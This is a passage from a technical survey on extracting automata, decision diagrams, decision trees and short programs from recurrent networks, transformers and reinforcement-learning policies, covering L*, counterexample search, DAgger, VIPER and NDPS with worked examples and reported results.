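A short loop answers the same question. It marks the first vertex, marks every neighbour of a marked vertex in each of two rounds, and then checks whether the last vertex is marked. Le and Weber therefore aim to extract a graph neural network, which updates every vertex from its neighbours in repeated rounds, with a small decision tree as the update rule. They assume that, for each path in that tree, the original network's activations linearly represent the result of running the loop with that path as the rule. The running time of their algorithm still grows exponentially with the number of vertices, so it is efficient only when the graph size is fixed, the number of rounds is constant and the tree is shallow.

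## State graphs and decision diagrams

In a graph, unlike in a decision tree, two branches can lead to the same node, which avoids repeated tests. A graph can also contain loops, so it can classify inputs of any length, such as sentences or sequences of events.

The standard graph for classifying strings is the deterministic finite automaton (DFA). It has a finite number of states, including a start state. Each state is labeled yes or no and has one move for each symbol of the alphabet, which leads to another state or back to the same one. The DFA classifies a string by beginning at the start state and following the move for each symbol in turn. The label of the last state is the string's classification.

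Suppose a network answers yes to a string of 0s and 1s when the number of 1s is divisible by three. A DFA can do the same with three states, one for each remainder. Reading a 0 leaves the state unchanged, and reading a 1 moves to the state for the next remainder, returning from 2 to 0.

Two strings can share a state if adding the same ending to both always produces the same answer. The strings 1 and 1111 can share one, but 1 and 11 cannot, because adding a 1 gives 11 (no) and 111 (yes). By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) restates, the smallest DFA has exactly one state for each group of strings that can share a state. If there are infinitely many such groups, no DFA can recognise the set exactly. The sets of strings that a DFA can recognise exactly are called regular languages.

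### Angluin's L* algorithm

*Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) showed that membership and equivalence queries are enough to learn any regular language exactly. Its algorithm, L*, keeps a table whose rows are strings and whose columns are endings. Each cell holds the network's answer to the row's string followed by the column's ending. L* treats strings with identical rows as the same state until a new column separates them.

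For the network that counts 1s, L* starts with the empty string as its only state and the empty ending as its only column. The network accepts the empty string and 0 but rejects 1. The string 1 therefore has a different row from the empty string and becomes a second state. The network also rejects its extensions, 10 and 11, so every transition now leads to a known state and L* can build a candidate DFA. In this DFA, a 1 leads from the accepting state to the rejecting state, and no transition leads back, so the DFA accepts only strings without any 1s.

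An equivalence query returns the counterexample 111, which the network accepts. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) describes a version of L* that uses the counterexample to find an ending that separates two strings it has wrongly put in the same state. Here the ending 1 separates the strings 1 and 11, so L* adds 1 as a column.

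| String | Answer with no ending | Answer with ending 1 | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | yes | no | 0 |
| 1 | no | no | 1 |
| 11 | no | yes | 2 |
| 0 | yes | no | 0 |
| 10 | no | no | 1 |
| 110 | no | yes | 2 |
| 111 | yes | no | 0 |

The row for 11 now differs from the rows of the other two states, so 11 becomes the third state. The row for 111 matches that of the empty string, so the missing transition goes from the third state back to the start. The new DFA is correct, and L* found it with two equivalence queries and membership queries on eleven different strings. *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (2026) works through a similar case, strings with an even number of a's and an even number of b's. Its first table also gives two states, although the smallest correct DFA has four.

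Testing only strings of at most two symbols would never have exposed the error, because the two-state DFA classifies all seven of them correctly. Of the eight strings with three symbols, only 111 is a counterexample. The error becomes easier to find as strings get longer, and at length 10 the DFA misclassifies 33% of them.

The distribution of string lengths therefore matters when random samples replace the equivalence query. Ye, Khmelnitsky and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L\* Algorithm in Presence of Noise*, generate each string by adding random symbols, with a fixed probability of stopping before each symbol. If that probability is 1/2, the average length is one symbol and the two-state DFA is wrong on 2.6% of strings, which is within the tolerance for ε = 0.05. If it is 1/10, the average length is nine and the DFA is wrong on 22%.

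Each counterexample adds at least one state, so L* needs no more equivalence queries than the smallest DFA has states. The table grows with the alphabet, because L* has to try every symbol from every state. A DFA with three states needs 7 rows for an alphabet of two symbols, but 150,001 rows for an alphabet of 50,000 tokens.

### States inside a recurrent network

A recurrent neural network reads a string one symbol at a time. After each symbol it updates its hidden state, a list of numbers, using only the previous hidden state and the new symbol. Its output depends only on the last hidden state. It therefore works much like a deterministic finite automaton (DFA), except that its hidden state can take an enormous number of values.

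Training can group these values into something close to a DFA. As Weiss (2021) recounts, Cleeremans and co-authors observed in 1989 that the hidden states of simple recurrent networks trained on a regular language form clusters resembling the states of its automaton. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) followed this process as they trained a network with 100 hidden units to tell whether a string contained an odd number of 1s. The training set was all strings of up to ten symbols. At first, the network developed a separate hidden state for every training string, forming a tree of 2,047 nodes. Then the hidden states began to merge, and once only finitely many remained, the network correctly classified much longer strings, including some with 10,000 symbols.

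In all 103,460 pairs of strings whose hidden states merged, both strings had the same correct answers for every possible ending, which is the condition for sharing a state in the smallest DFA. Some redundant states can still remain because hidden states reached by short strings may not merge. Van Rossem and Saxe obtained these automata by reading the hidden states directly.

Reading a DFA off the hidden states is harder when the hidden states that represent the same DFA state aren't identical. In 1996, Omlin and Giles divided the range of each hidden value into equal intervals and treated each resulting cell as a state. With two intervals per value, a network with 50 hidden values has 2^50 cells, or about 10^15. Later methods grouped the hidden states into a fixed number of clusters, but the user had to choose the number in advance.

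### Finding counterexamples in the hidden states

Weiss and colleagues build the DFA with L* and use the network's hidden states only to answer L*'s equivalence queries, which check whether a proposed DFA matches the network.

1. It begins with all hidden states in a single cell. The cells serve as the states of a second, rougher automaton, and the program finds the moves from each cell by running the network from one sample hidden state in it.
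2. It explores the two automata in parallel and records which DFA state corresponds to each cell.
3. If the network and the DFA give different answers to a string reached on the way, it returns that string as a counterexample.
4. If one cell corresponds to two DFA states, it takes an ending that separates those states, adds it to the strings that led to the cell and runs the network on the results. If the DFA is wrong about any of them, that string is a counterexample. If not, the cell contains hidden states that the network treats differently, so the program splits it and starts exploring again.
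5. If it finishes exploring without a conflict, it accepts the DFA.

For the two-state DFA above, the empty string and the string 1 start in the same cell but lead to different DFA states. The network also classifies them differently, so the program splits the cell. If the string 11 then falls in a cell of its own, the program continues to 111 and finds the counterexample. But if 11 shares a cell with 1, the program stops exploring there and accepts the wrong DFA.

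To make such errors less likely, Weiss and colleagues make the first split very fine, with up to 1,024 cells in their experiments. They also supply one string that should be accepted and one that should be rejected, and the program checks every proposed DFA against both. They point out that passing the program's checks does not prove that a DFA is equivalent to the network.

Every counterexample is genuine because the program has checked it on the network. L* adds a state only when the network's outputs require one, so the DFA never has more states than an exact description of the network would need. Methods that turn cells directly into states can't guarantee this, since a poor division of the hidden states can create unnecessary DFA states.

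### Experiments on recurrent networks

Weiss and colleagues first tested their method on the Tomita grammars, seven standard regular languages of 0s and 1s that need at most five states. One of them, similar to the example above, contains the strings in which the number of 0s minus the number of 1s is divisible by three. The method recovered the correct DFA from each of the seven networks in under two seconds.

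They then generated random DFAs with ten states and three symbols and trained networks with 50, 100 or 500 hidden values on them. With a limit of 30 seconds, eight of the nine extracted DFAs had 10 or 11 states and one had 155. Average fidelity was at least 99.8% at every length tested, up to 1,000 symbols. For 36 of a larger set of 54 random languages, the program accepted a DFA identical to the original. For another, it stopped too early and returned a poor match with only two states. On the same kind of networks, Omlin and Giles's method with two intervals per value did not finish within 1,000 seconds and often produced more than 60,000 states.

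Weiss and colleagues used the language of balanced parentheses to compare hidden states with random sampling as a source of counterexamples. The alphabet was the 26 letters and the two parentheses, and the training strings had up to 11 levels of nesting. They trained two recurrent networks, a GRU and an LSTM, and allowed 400 seconds for each extraction.

| Network | Source of counterexamples | Fidelity on training strings | Deepest nesting the DFA could handle |
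|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | hidden states | 99.98% | 8 |
| GRU | random strings | 87.12% | 2 |
| LSTM | hidden states | 99.98% | 8 |
| LSTM | random strings | 94.19% | 3 |

Each counterexample added one more level of nesting to the DFA. A uniformly random string rarely contains such a counterexample, since six random symbols form ((())) only once in 482 million draws. But uniform sampling is a weak baseline. The DFA from random sampling disagreed with the GRU on about 13% of the training strings, so testing it on those strings would have produced a counterexample after eight tries on average.

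The search through the hidden states also exposed mistakes in the networks. One of the last counterexamples for the GRU was an unbalanced string that the GRU accepted, although it had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly. An LSTM that recognised simple email addresses made no errors on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, but the program found within a few seconds that the LSTM accepted 25.net and 5x.nem, which contain no @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexample for this network in 400 seconds.

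### Using only the network's answers

The search for counterexamples requires a hidden state that the program can read and restart from. Mayr and Yovine (2018), in *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks*, instead run L* with sampled equivalence queries, as described in the section on choosing queries. They need only the network's yes or no answers, and they get a PAC guarantee if the proposed DFA passes.

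If the network's language is not regular, L* may never stop. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) notes that Mayr and Yovine therefore limit the number of states and the length of the strings in membership queries. Stopping at a limit still gives a DFA, but the DFA has not passed its final test, so it has no PAC guarantee. A limit on length can also hide an error completely, as a limit of two symbols would in the counting example.

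Sometimes the user only wants to know whether the network violates a particular rule. In *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Mayr, Visca and Yovine use queries to learn the set of strings that the network accepts but the rule forbids. For the email network, the rule could be that every accepted string contains an @ sign. Describing the network's full behaviour may take an enormous DFA, but if the network never breaks the rule, the set of violations is empty and a DFA with a single state describes it. Because the program checks a random sample of strings, it might miss rare violations such as 25.net.

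### How mistakes and nesting multiply states

A single wrong answer can add many states to an exact DFA. Suppose the network that counts 1s misclassifies only one string, which is 20 symbols long. To recognise that string, the exact DFA needs an extra state for each of its prefixes, from the empty string to the full 20 symbols, so it grows from 3 states to 24. Random sampling would almost certainly miss the mistake, as it would the single string in the section on choosing queries, and leave the DFA at 3 states. A method that searches hard for counterexamples is more likely to find the mistake, and would then have to add the 21 extra states.

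For this reason, Weiss and colleagues could not extract a useful DFA from the email network. After 178 seconds, L* produced one with 134 states that did little better than chance on the training strings, and the next round ran out of time. They report that this happens whenever a network has failed to learn the intended language, and that such failures are common even among networks with perfect test scores.

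To study the effect of noise, Ye and colleagues added errors to several hundred random DFAs, then ran a variant of L* with sampled equivalence queries and a limit on the number of rounds. When the errors were random, the extracted DFA was usually closer to the original than the noisy version was, because random errors have no pattern that a few states could capture. When the errors followed a rule based on counting symbols, the extracted DFA came closer to the noisy version, which is a failure if the goal is accuracy but not if it is fidelity.

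Nesting causes a different problem, because no DFA recognises balanced parentheses at every depth. A string with k unclosed parentheses needs exactly k closing ones, so each k requires its own state, and a DFA has finitely many states. It can therefore only cover nesting up to a fixed depth. For depth 8 and one type of bracket, it needs ten states, one for each depth from 0 to 8 and one for strings already ruled out. With two types of bracket, it must also track the order in which they opened, which takes 512 states. Such a DFA may be correct up to the chosen depth, but it rejects every deeper string.

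### Decision diagrams for inputs of fixed length

If all inputs have the same number of yes/no features, the graph needs no loops. A binary decision diagram tests one feature at each node, like a decision tree, but its branches can rejoin. In an ordered diagram, every path tests the features in the same order. The following diagram represents the running example, "at least two of a, b and c".

| Node | Test | If no | If yes |
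|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | go to node 2 | go to node 3 |
| 2 | b | answer no | go to node 4 |
| 3 | b | go to node 4 | answer yes |
| 4 | c | answer no | answer yes |

Node 4 handles every input in which exactly one of a and b is yes. The five-test tree needs two separate tests of c for these cases. The saving grows quickly with the number of features. In a majority vote of 15 features, a node only needs to record how many yeses and noes have come before. The eighth yes or no decides the vote, so each count runs from 0 to 7 and the diagram has 8 × 8 = 64 nodes. A tree for the same vote needs at least 12,869 tests.

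The order in which a diagram tests the features can greatly affect its size. The diagram for the earlier formula with 20 pairs, x₁y₁ ∨ x₂y₂ ∨ … ∨ x₂₀y₂₀, needs only 40 nodes if it tests each pair together. If it tests all the x's before any of the y's, it needs a separate node for each combination of yes and no answers to the x's, which takes more than a million nodes.

Shih, Darwiche and Choi (2019) extract ordered decision diagrams from binarized networks, whose weights and unit outputs take only two values. Fixing the order of the input variables turns each input into a string of fixed length, so they can use an L*-style learning algorithm. They answer the equivalence queries exactly, but only for a chosen region of inputs. Each unit in a binarized network follows a simple logical rule, so they can write the statement "the network and the diagram disagree on some input in this region"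 as a logical formula. A SAT solver, a program that decides whether a formula can be true, then either finds a counterexample or proves that there is none.

Unlike a sample, this proof covers every input in the region. But the solver needs access to the network's weights, and in the worst case its running time grows exponentially. The diagram can also become too large to build, depending on the network and the order of the features.

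A diagram makes it easy to answer questions about the whole function. For example, the share of inputs that get a yes can be found with one calculation per node, starting at the bottom. In the running example, with all eight rows equally likely, the share is 1/2 at node 4, 1/4 at node 2 and 3/4 at node 3. The share at the root is the average of those at nodes 2 and 3, which is 1/2. For the majority vote of 15, this method takes 64 small calculations instead of checking all 32,768 inputs.

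*On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) uses diagrams to measure a network's robustness. One measure is the minimum number of features that must change to change the answer, averaged over all inputs. In the running example, this number is 2 when all inputs agree and 1 otherwise, so the average is 1.25. In a case study on handwritten digits, two networks trained on the same data were both very accurate but differed greatly in robustness.

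This method converts the network directly, without queries. A single unit is fairly easy to convert if its weights are small whole numbers, because each node only has to record the sum so far. Combining many units is harder, so the method also uses sentential decision diagrams, which can branch on conditions involving several features at once. In the experiments, these diagrams were compact.

### Weighted automata for numerical outputs

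Unlike a DFA, a weighted automaton can represent a network that outputs probabilities or other numbers. Each of its states holds a number, and each input symbol replaces these numbers with weighted sums of the old ones. The output is a weighted sum of the final numbers.

A program can learn one by filling an L*-style table with the network's numerical outputs. The following table is for a network that outputs the number of 1s in a string.

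| String | No ending | Ending 1 | Ending 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 11 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

All three rows differ, and every further 1 would add another distinct row, so L* would add states forever. But the third row is twice the second minus the first, and a weighted automaton does not need a new state for a row that is a weighted sum of other rows, so two states are enough. One always holds the number 1 and the other holds the count, and reading a 1 adds the first number to the second. Weighted automata can count without limit in some cases where a DFA cannot.

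The complete table, with every string as a row and every ending as a column, is called the Hankel matrix. The number of states in the smallest weighted automaton equals the matrix's rank, which is its number of independent rows. Spectral learning fills in part of the matrix, finds the closest matrix of a chosen rank and calculates the automaton's weights from it. Weiss lists a 2018 study by Ayache and co-authors that applied this approach to recurrent networks.

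*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) extends it to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer uses an attention mechanism instead of a running hidden state. The mechanism weights each symbol in the string according to how well it matches the last symbol, then takes a weighted average of values assigned to the symbols.

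Agarwal and colleagues use the weights of a one-layer transformer to rewrite this calculation as a recurrent network that keeps a running average. Their construction wrongly divides the final result by the total weight, which the running average has already taken into account. For two equally weighted symbols with values 2 and 4, the formulas as printed give 1.5 instead of 3. The construction also wrongly assumes that the last symbol is known from the start. A network that reads from left to right would have to keep a separate running average for every symbol that might come last.

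Neither problem affects the second step, spectral learning, because the program can fill in the Hankel matrix with the transformer's outputs. This step therefore needs only queries, but far too many for a real language model. With two symbols and a maximum length of 10 for both strings and endings, the matrix has about 4 million entries. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a maximum length of only 2, it has about 6 × 10^18. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this exponential growth and report no experiments.

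A finite weighted automaton cannot always reproduce even very simple attention exactly. If a transformer gives all symbols equal weight and assigns the value 1 to "1" and 0 to "0", it outputs the share of 1s in the string, which is a/(a + b) for a 1s followed by b 0s. In a table of these shares with a row for each a and a column for each b, no finite set of rows yields all the others as weighted sums, so no finite weighted automaton computes the share for strings of every length. An extracted automaton can match it only approximately or up to a fixed length.

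### Tree automata for nested structure

An automaton that reads trees instead of strings does not need extra states to handle nesting. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* encodes each opening parenthesis as a node with two branches. The left branch holds whatever is inside the parentheses, and the right branch holds the matching closing parenthesis followed by the rest of the string.

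A tree automaton works from the leaves upwards and gives each node a state based on its symbol and the states of its branches. Two states are enough for balanced parentheses. An empty piece gets the state "balanced". A closing parenthesis followed by a balanced piece gets the state "closed". An opening parenthesis with a balanced left branch and a closed right branch gets the state "balanced". These rules work at any depth, whereas the DFAs of Weiss and colleagues worked only up to eight levels. But the user has to specify in advance which symbols open and close a pair.

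An earlier method by Barbot and co-authors learned such automata from recurrent networks, searching their hidden states for counterexamples. The 2026 paper replaces this search with randomly generated trees, so it needs only the network's yes-or-no answers and also works on transformers. It also addresses a gap in the earlier method, which never queried the network on unbalanced strings and recorded the answer for them as no.

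This assumption had a large effect for a transformer trained to recognise balanced parentheses. With the assumption, the program made 136 membership queries and returned a two-state automaton that accepts exactly the balanced strings. When the program instead used the network's actual outputs on unbalanced strings, the automaton grew to 53 states. The network accepted 9,535 of the 12,001 unbalanced strings that the program tried, some with too many opening and some with too many closing parentheses. The learning algorithm chose these strings, so the proportion does not estimate how often the network makes such mistakes in general. However, the mistakes show that the two-state automaton was misleading. With the assumption, even a network that accepted every string would have produced the same automaton, because accepting a balanced string is always correct.

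The new method also checks whether the simpler assumption is safe. On 15 artificial languages where the assumption was safe, none of the 24,228 unbalanced strings was accepted, and both versions produced the same grammar.

### Very large alphabets

L* can't try every symbol if the symbols are measurements, such as temperatures, with infinitely many possible values. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) labels each move with a range of numbers instead of a single symbol. For inputs with several measurements, the label is a box with one range per measurement.

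The method uses a fixed set of recorded runs, which include the network's hidden state after every step, and makes no further queries. It first combines the runs into a tree, in which runs share a path until their inputs fall into different ranges. It then merges states that have the same answer and similar hidden states. If two runs pass through the same ranges but get different answers, the ranges are too wide and the user has to choose narrower ones.

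Slimi and colleagues tested the method on the seven Tomita grammars and on versions of them in which numbers from 0 to 10 replace one symbol and negative numbers down to −10 replace the other. The extracted automata had one to four states and matched the networks on all test strings. But the user had supplied the division between negative and non-negative numbers, which reduced the infinite alphabet to the original two symbols. The experiments therefore do not show how well the method works on real measurements, where the relevant ranges are usually unknown.

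## Trees and programs that copy a control policy

At each step, a policy receives the current state of its environment, such as the position and speed of a car, and chooses an action, such as steering left. The environment then moves to a new state and gives a reward. The return is the sum of the rewards, usually with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. Reinforcement learning trains a network to choose actions that lead to a high return.

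A policy is a function from states to actions, so the methods of the earlier sections can copy it as they would a classifier. Unlike a classifier's output, however, a policy's action affects its next input. A single wrong action can therefore take the copy to states that the network never visited and that the copy was not trained on.

### How small errors compound

Suppose a network steers a car on a road with three positions (left, centre and right) and a ditch on each side. At every step, the car can go straight or move one position to either side. There is then a 1% chance that wind pushes it one position left or right. The network steers the car straight from the centre and back to the centre from either side, so the car never ends up in a ditch.

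The network keeps the car in the centre 99% of the time, so the model "always go straight" has 99% fidelity on the states that the network visits. When the model drives, however, it does not correct the car after a gust. Starting from the centre, the car lands in a ditch after 400 steps on average. The car is off-centre for about half of those steps, and there the model's action differs from the network's, so the model's fidelity on the states it visits itself is only about 50%.

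Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a bound on this effect that two of them had proved earlier. If each of T steps carries a penalty between 0 and 1, and the copy disagrees with the network on a share ε of the states the network visits, the copy's total penalty exceeds the network's by at most T²ε. This is because an episode contains Tε disagreements on average, and each can increase the penalty on up to T steps.

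The number of mistakes can actually grow with the square of T. Ross and colleagues give the example of predicting each item in a sequence from the one before. A model that errs 1% of the time when given the correct previous item would make one mistake in 100 items. If it has to use its own previous prediction instead, a mistake can persist until another one cancels it, and their formula gives about 29 mistakes.

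A similar bound for discounted returns follows in two steps. Assume that every reward lies between −Rmax and Rmax, and let ε be the disagreement on the network's states when step t has weight γ^t. These weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the expected weighted number of disagreements is ε/(1 − γ). At worst, a disagreement replaces the highest reward with the lowest at every later step, which costs 2·Rmax/(1 − γ). The copy's return therefore falls short of the network's by at most

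2·Rmax·ε/(1 − γ)².

The largest loss possible with such rewards is 2·Rmax/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, a disagreement of 1% makes the two expressions equal, at 200·Rmax, so the bound rules nothing out. Nor is it too pessimistic. The opening step of an episode has 1% of the total weight at γ = 0.99, so a copy that errs only there has 99% fidelity and can still lose everything if the error is irreversible. Limiting the loss to a tenth of the maximum takes a disagreement of at most 0.1%. By the earlier formula for a fixed model, confirming that with δ = 0.05 takes about 3,000 queries without a single disagreement. (The section on first-order logic programs describes a tighter certificate for policies written in Prolog.)

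Some mistakes do more harm than others, but the bound assumes that every mistake does as much harm as possible, and fidelity counts all mistakes equally. In the pole-balancing experiment described earlier, two trees with similar fidelity earned very different rewards. A push in the wrong direction does little harm while the pole is nearly upright, but it ends the episode when the pole is about to fall.

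### Querying the network on the copy's own states

Ross and colleagues introduced DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, to train the copy on the states that it will actually reach.

1. Run the network in the environment and record each state with the network's action.
2. Train a copy on the record.
3. Run the copy, and query the network for its action in every state that the copy reaches.
4. Add these answers to the record and train a new copy on all of it.
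5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several times, and keep the copy that does best in validation.

In the driving example, the copy from step 2 may always go straight, especially if the network's recorded run contained no gusts. When this copy drives, it spends half its time at the sides, so the record soon contains many of these states, each paired with the network's answer, "steer back". A tree with two tests can then match the network everywhere.

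DAgger can also let the network control some of the steps in the early rounds, because a poor copy may reach states that a better one never would. Ross and colleagues report that the simplest version, in which the network acts only in the first round, often works best. They developed the method for any expert, and in one experiment a human supplied the steering for a racing game. A trained network is a more convenient expert than a human because it can label any number of states.

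For suitable learning methods, after enough rounds, at least one copy provably has a total loss at most about uTε higher than the network's, plus a constant. The factor u is the most extra loss that a single wrong action can cause if the network takes over afterwards. If the network can recover within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows in proportion to T instead of T². If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the episode, u can be as large as T, and the bound grows with T² again. The term ε is the error of the best permitted model on all the collected states. More rounds cannot reduce it if the target form is too small to express what the network does.

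### Giving more weight to costly mistakes

DAgger treats all disagreements alike. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which concentrates on states where a wrong action costs most. It uses the function Q(s, a), the return to expect from taking action a in state s and following the network's policy from then on. V(s) is the same quantity for the network's own action. VIPER gives each state the weight

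V(s) − min Q(s, a),

where the minimum is over all actions, so the weight is the cost of the worst one. VIPER collects states as DAgger does. Before training each tree, it draws a new training set from the record, picking states in proportion to their weights, and then runs CART on it.

In the driving example, the worst action at the side of the road puts the car in the ditch and loses all future reward. The worst action in the centre moves the car to one side, and it then ends up in the ditch only if a gust immediately pushes it the same way, which has a probability of 0.5%. States at the side therefore get 200 times the weight of states in the centre. Even if the record contains only the network's own driving, with 1% of states at the sides, those states make up two-thirds of the new training set.

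The weight is a cautious estimate because it assumes the worst action, whatever the tree would do. Computing it also requires more than the network's chosen actions. Some networks estimate Q directly. For those that only give a probability for each action, VIPER replaces Q with the logarithms of the probabilities, so it treats an action as bad if the network hardly ever takes it.

Bastani and colleagues construct an environment in which the copy with higher fidelity to the network performs worse. One copy differs from the network only in the state where the network turns towards the goal, so it receives no reward. The other differs in almost every state but receives nearly the full return at a second goal. They prove that DAgger with their weights has a better guarantee than the original if the copy performs well in the critical states. The proof does not cover decision trees because it assumes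 a training loss that is convex in the model's parameters.

The table shows results for four tasks. Half-cheetah is a simulated running robot, and toy Pong is a simplified version of the video game, with a wall instead of an opponent.

| Task | Network's return | Tree's return | Nodes in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| pole balancing | 200.0 | 200.0 | 3 |
| toy Pong | 250 | 250 | 31 |
| Atari Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | 769 |
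| half-cheetah | 4,189 | 4,014 | 9,757 |

For Atari Pong, the network received images of the screen, but the tree received a few numbers, such as the position and speed of the ball. The weights made the tree much smaller. To reach a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes, while DAgger, which lacked the weights, needed 3,459. DAgger needed 7,967 for a perfect score. Copying a network also worked better than learning a tree policy directly. On pole balancing, an existing method of direct learning earned a reward of only 104.3 after 200,000 episodes.

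A tree with 769 nodes has 384 tests, too many for a person to survey. The half-cheetah tree has more tests than the largest of the 2026 multi-agent trees described earlier. Bastani and colleagues chose trees mainly because a program can check them.

When several agents act together, how much harm a wrong action does also depends on what the others do. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extends VIPER to this case by growing one tree per agent, adding one level to each tree in turn. While growing a tree, the program predicts how the other agents' finished trees will act and drops cases in which too few of them would act correctly, because one correct action may then achieve little. In three simulated environments, trees of at most six levels coordinated better when trained this way than separately.

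### What the proofs cover

A decision tree divides the possible states into boxes and assigns one action to each. In toy Pong, the ball and paddle move according to simple linear rules. Bastani and colleagues could therefore write the statement "the tree loses from some starting position" as a logical formula made of linear inequalities, and a solver could search for such a position.

The solver found a case where the tree fails, although the tree had scored perfectly in 50 test games. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could oscillate and miss it. The original network did not fail in this case, so the fault came from the extraction. Bastani and colleagues tried two separate repairs, adding a test at the top of the tree and lengthening the paddle from 8 to 9 units. With either repair, the solver proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses, provided the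 ball starts in the upper half of the screen with at least a minimum vertical speed.

The other proofs are narrower. For a tree that moves the cart to the right, the solver proved that the pole stays up, but only for ten steps and with a linear approximation of the physics. Another proof concerns stability, meaning that the cart and pole settle into the target position from any nearby state. Neither the extracted tree nor its network was stable, so Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree from a classical controller instead. They proved that this tree is stable in a small region around the target, using a polynomial approximation of the physics.

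They also calculated how far the inputs of the Atari Pong tree can change before its action changes. The calculation took under three seconds for each of five states. A verification tool for neural networks, applied to a network trained on the same kind of input, took 12 to 649 seconds for four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

All these results concern the tree, and the section on high fidelity scores discusses whether they carry over to the network.

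### When a small tree cannot follow the network

A tree small enough to read may be unable to express the network's policy, and imitation can then place the tree's few tests badly. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, compared VIPER with OMDT, which uses an optimisation solver to search for the tree with the highest return instead of copying a policy. They limited all trees to three levels, or at most seven tests, and gave VIPER the best possible policy to copy. On their scale, a random policy scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 1.

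Within two hours, OMDT found trees that did at least as well as VIPER's on 11 of 13 small problems, and clearly better on several. One problem was to cross a frozen lake of 12 × 12 squares without falling into a hole, on ice that makes some moves go astray. VIPER scored 0.19 and OMDT 0.68. The policy that VIPER copied often crossed the right-hand part of the lake, so VIPER's tree used some of its tests to choose actions there. But the small tree could not reproduce the route there, and its moves led into holes on the left. Weighting the states does not solve this problem, because the weights are calculated as if the original policy takes over after a mistake.

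OMDT needs a complete description of the environment, including the probability of every possible transition, while VIPER only needs to run the environment. OMDT's computing time can also grow exponentially. For tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, which has 2,424 states, OMDT reached only 0.43 in two hours, while VIPER reached 0.80.

In a task that involved steering a robot through a three-dimensional grid, a tree that copied the best policy exactly needed 68 tests, but OMDT found a tree with seven tests that achieved the same return. Someone who needs a readable controller would choose the smaller tree. It can't replace an exact copy for understanding a given network, because OMDT never queries the network and a tree with the same return may choose different actions.

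### Programs as a target form

Most of the trees above have a fixed action at each leaf, which works better for choosing between left and right than for deciding how hard to accelerate. A program can calculate a number in each branch and use earlier sensor readings. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) extracts such programs from networks that drive in the racing simulator TORCS.

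The programming language contains constants, arithmetic, a command that reads a sensor's value from a chosen earlier step, and a command that combines a series of recent readings. There are far too many possible programs to search, so the user supplies a sketch, which is a grammar that restricts their shape. For racing, the sketch permits if-statements that choose between PID controllers. A PID controller keeps a measured quantity near a target by adding three terms, based on the current error, the sum of recent errors and the latest change in the error.

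The search method, NDPS (Neurally Directed Program Search), works as follows.

1. It lets the network drive one lap and records the sensor readings and the network's actions.
2. It lists program templates that fit the sketch, short ones first, and adjusts their constants to match the recorded actions. Of the programs that match well, it starts with the one that earns the highest reward.
3. It lets the current program drive a lap, queries the network for its action at each step, and adds the answers to the record, as in DAgger.
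4. It examines programs with a similar structure and picks the one whose actions have the smallest total distance from the network's.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the reward stops improving.

Finding a program that matches the network is easier than searching directly for one that earns a high reward, because reward depends on a long series of actions and can change abruptly when the program changes slightly.

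One program that NDPS found controls acceleration. Rewritten in plainer notation, it is:

```
if -0.001 < track_position < 0.001:
    target = 0.44
else:
    target = 0.40
error = target - engine_speed
acceleration = 3.97 * error
             + 0.01 * (sum of the last five errors)
             + 48.79 * (previous engine_speed - engine_speed)
```

The if-statement checks whether the car is almost exactly on the centre line. If it is, the program aims for an engine speed of 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. Otherwise it aims for 0.40. If the engine has been running steadily at 0.42, the acceleration is about +0.08 on the centre line and −0.08 elsewhere. The last line opposes any change in engine speed and has by far the largest coefficient. If engine speed has just risen from 0.41 to 0.42, this line contributes −0.49 and outweighs the others, so the car eases off even on the centre line. The program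 uses only two of the 29 available sensors.

A program this short is also easy to check. Verma and colleagues proved that if the last six readings of engine speed differ by less than 0.006 in total, the acceleration changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next.

The table gives average lap times on two tracks, in minutes and seconds, for the network, NDPS and versions of the search that each omit one part. Each search had a time limit of twelve hours.

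| Driver | CG-Speedway-1 | Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| network | 0:54.27 | 1:49.66 |
| NDPS | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
| NDPS without if-statements | 1:01.60 | 2:45.13 |
| search without a network to copy | 2:07.09 | did not finish |
| NDPS without queries on the program's own laps | did not finish | did not finish |
| NDPS without a sketch | did not finish | did not finish |

The programs took 13% longer than the network on the easier track and 45% longer on Aalborg. Without step 3, a program trained only on the network's laps could not complete a lap itself, which shows how much compounding errors matter. The if-statements hardly affected the lap times.

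### Adapting the network to the program

NDPS and VIPER copy a network that may do things no short program can express. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Le and colleagues, 2019) introduced PROPEL, which reduces this gap between network and program by changing the network as well.

1. It starts from a program, which may be a simple hand-written controller.
2. It keeps the program fixed and trains a network whose output, multiplied by a small number, is added to the program's. The combined policy can improve on the program but stays close to it.
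3. It uses DAgger to find a new program that imitates the combined policy.
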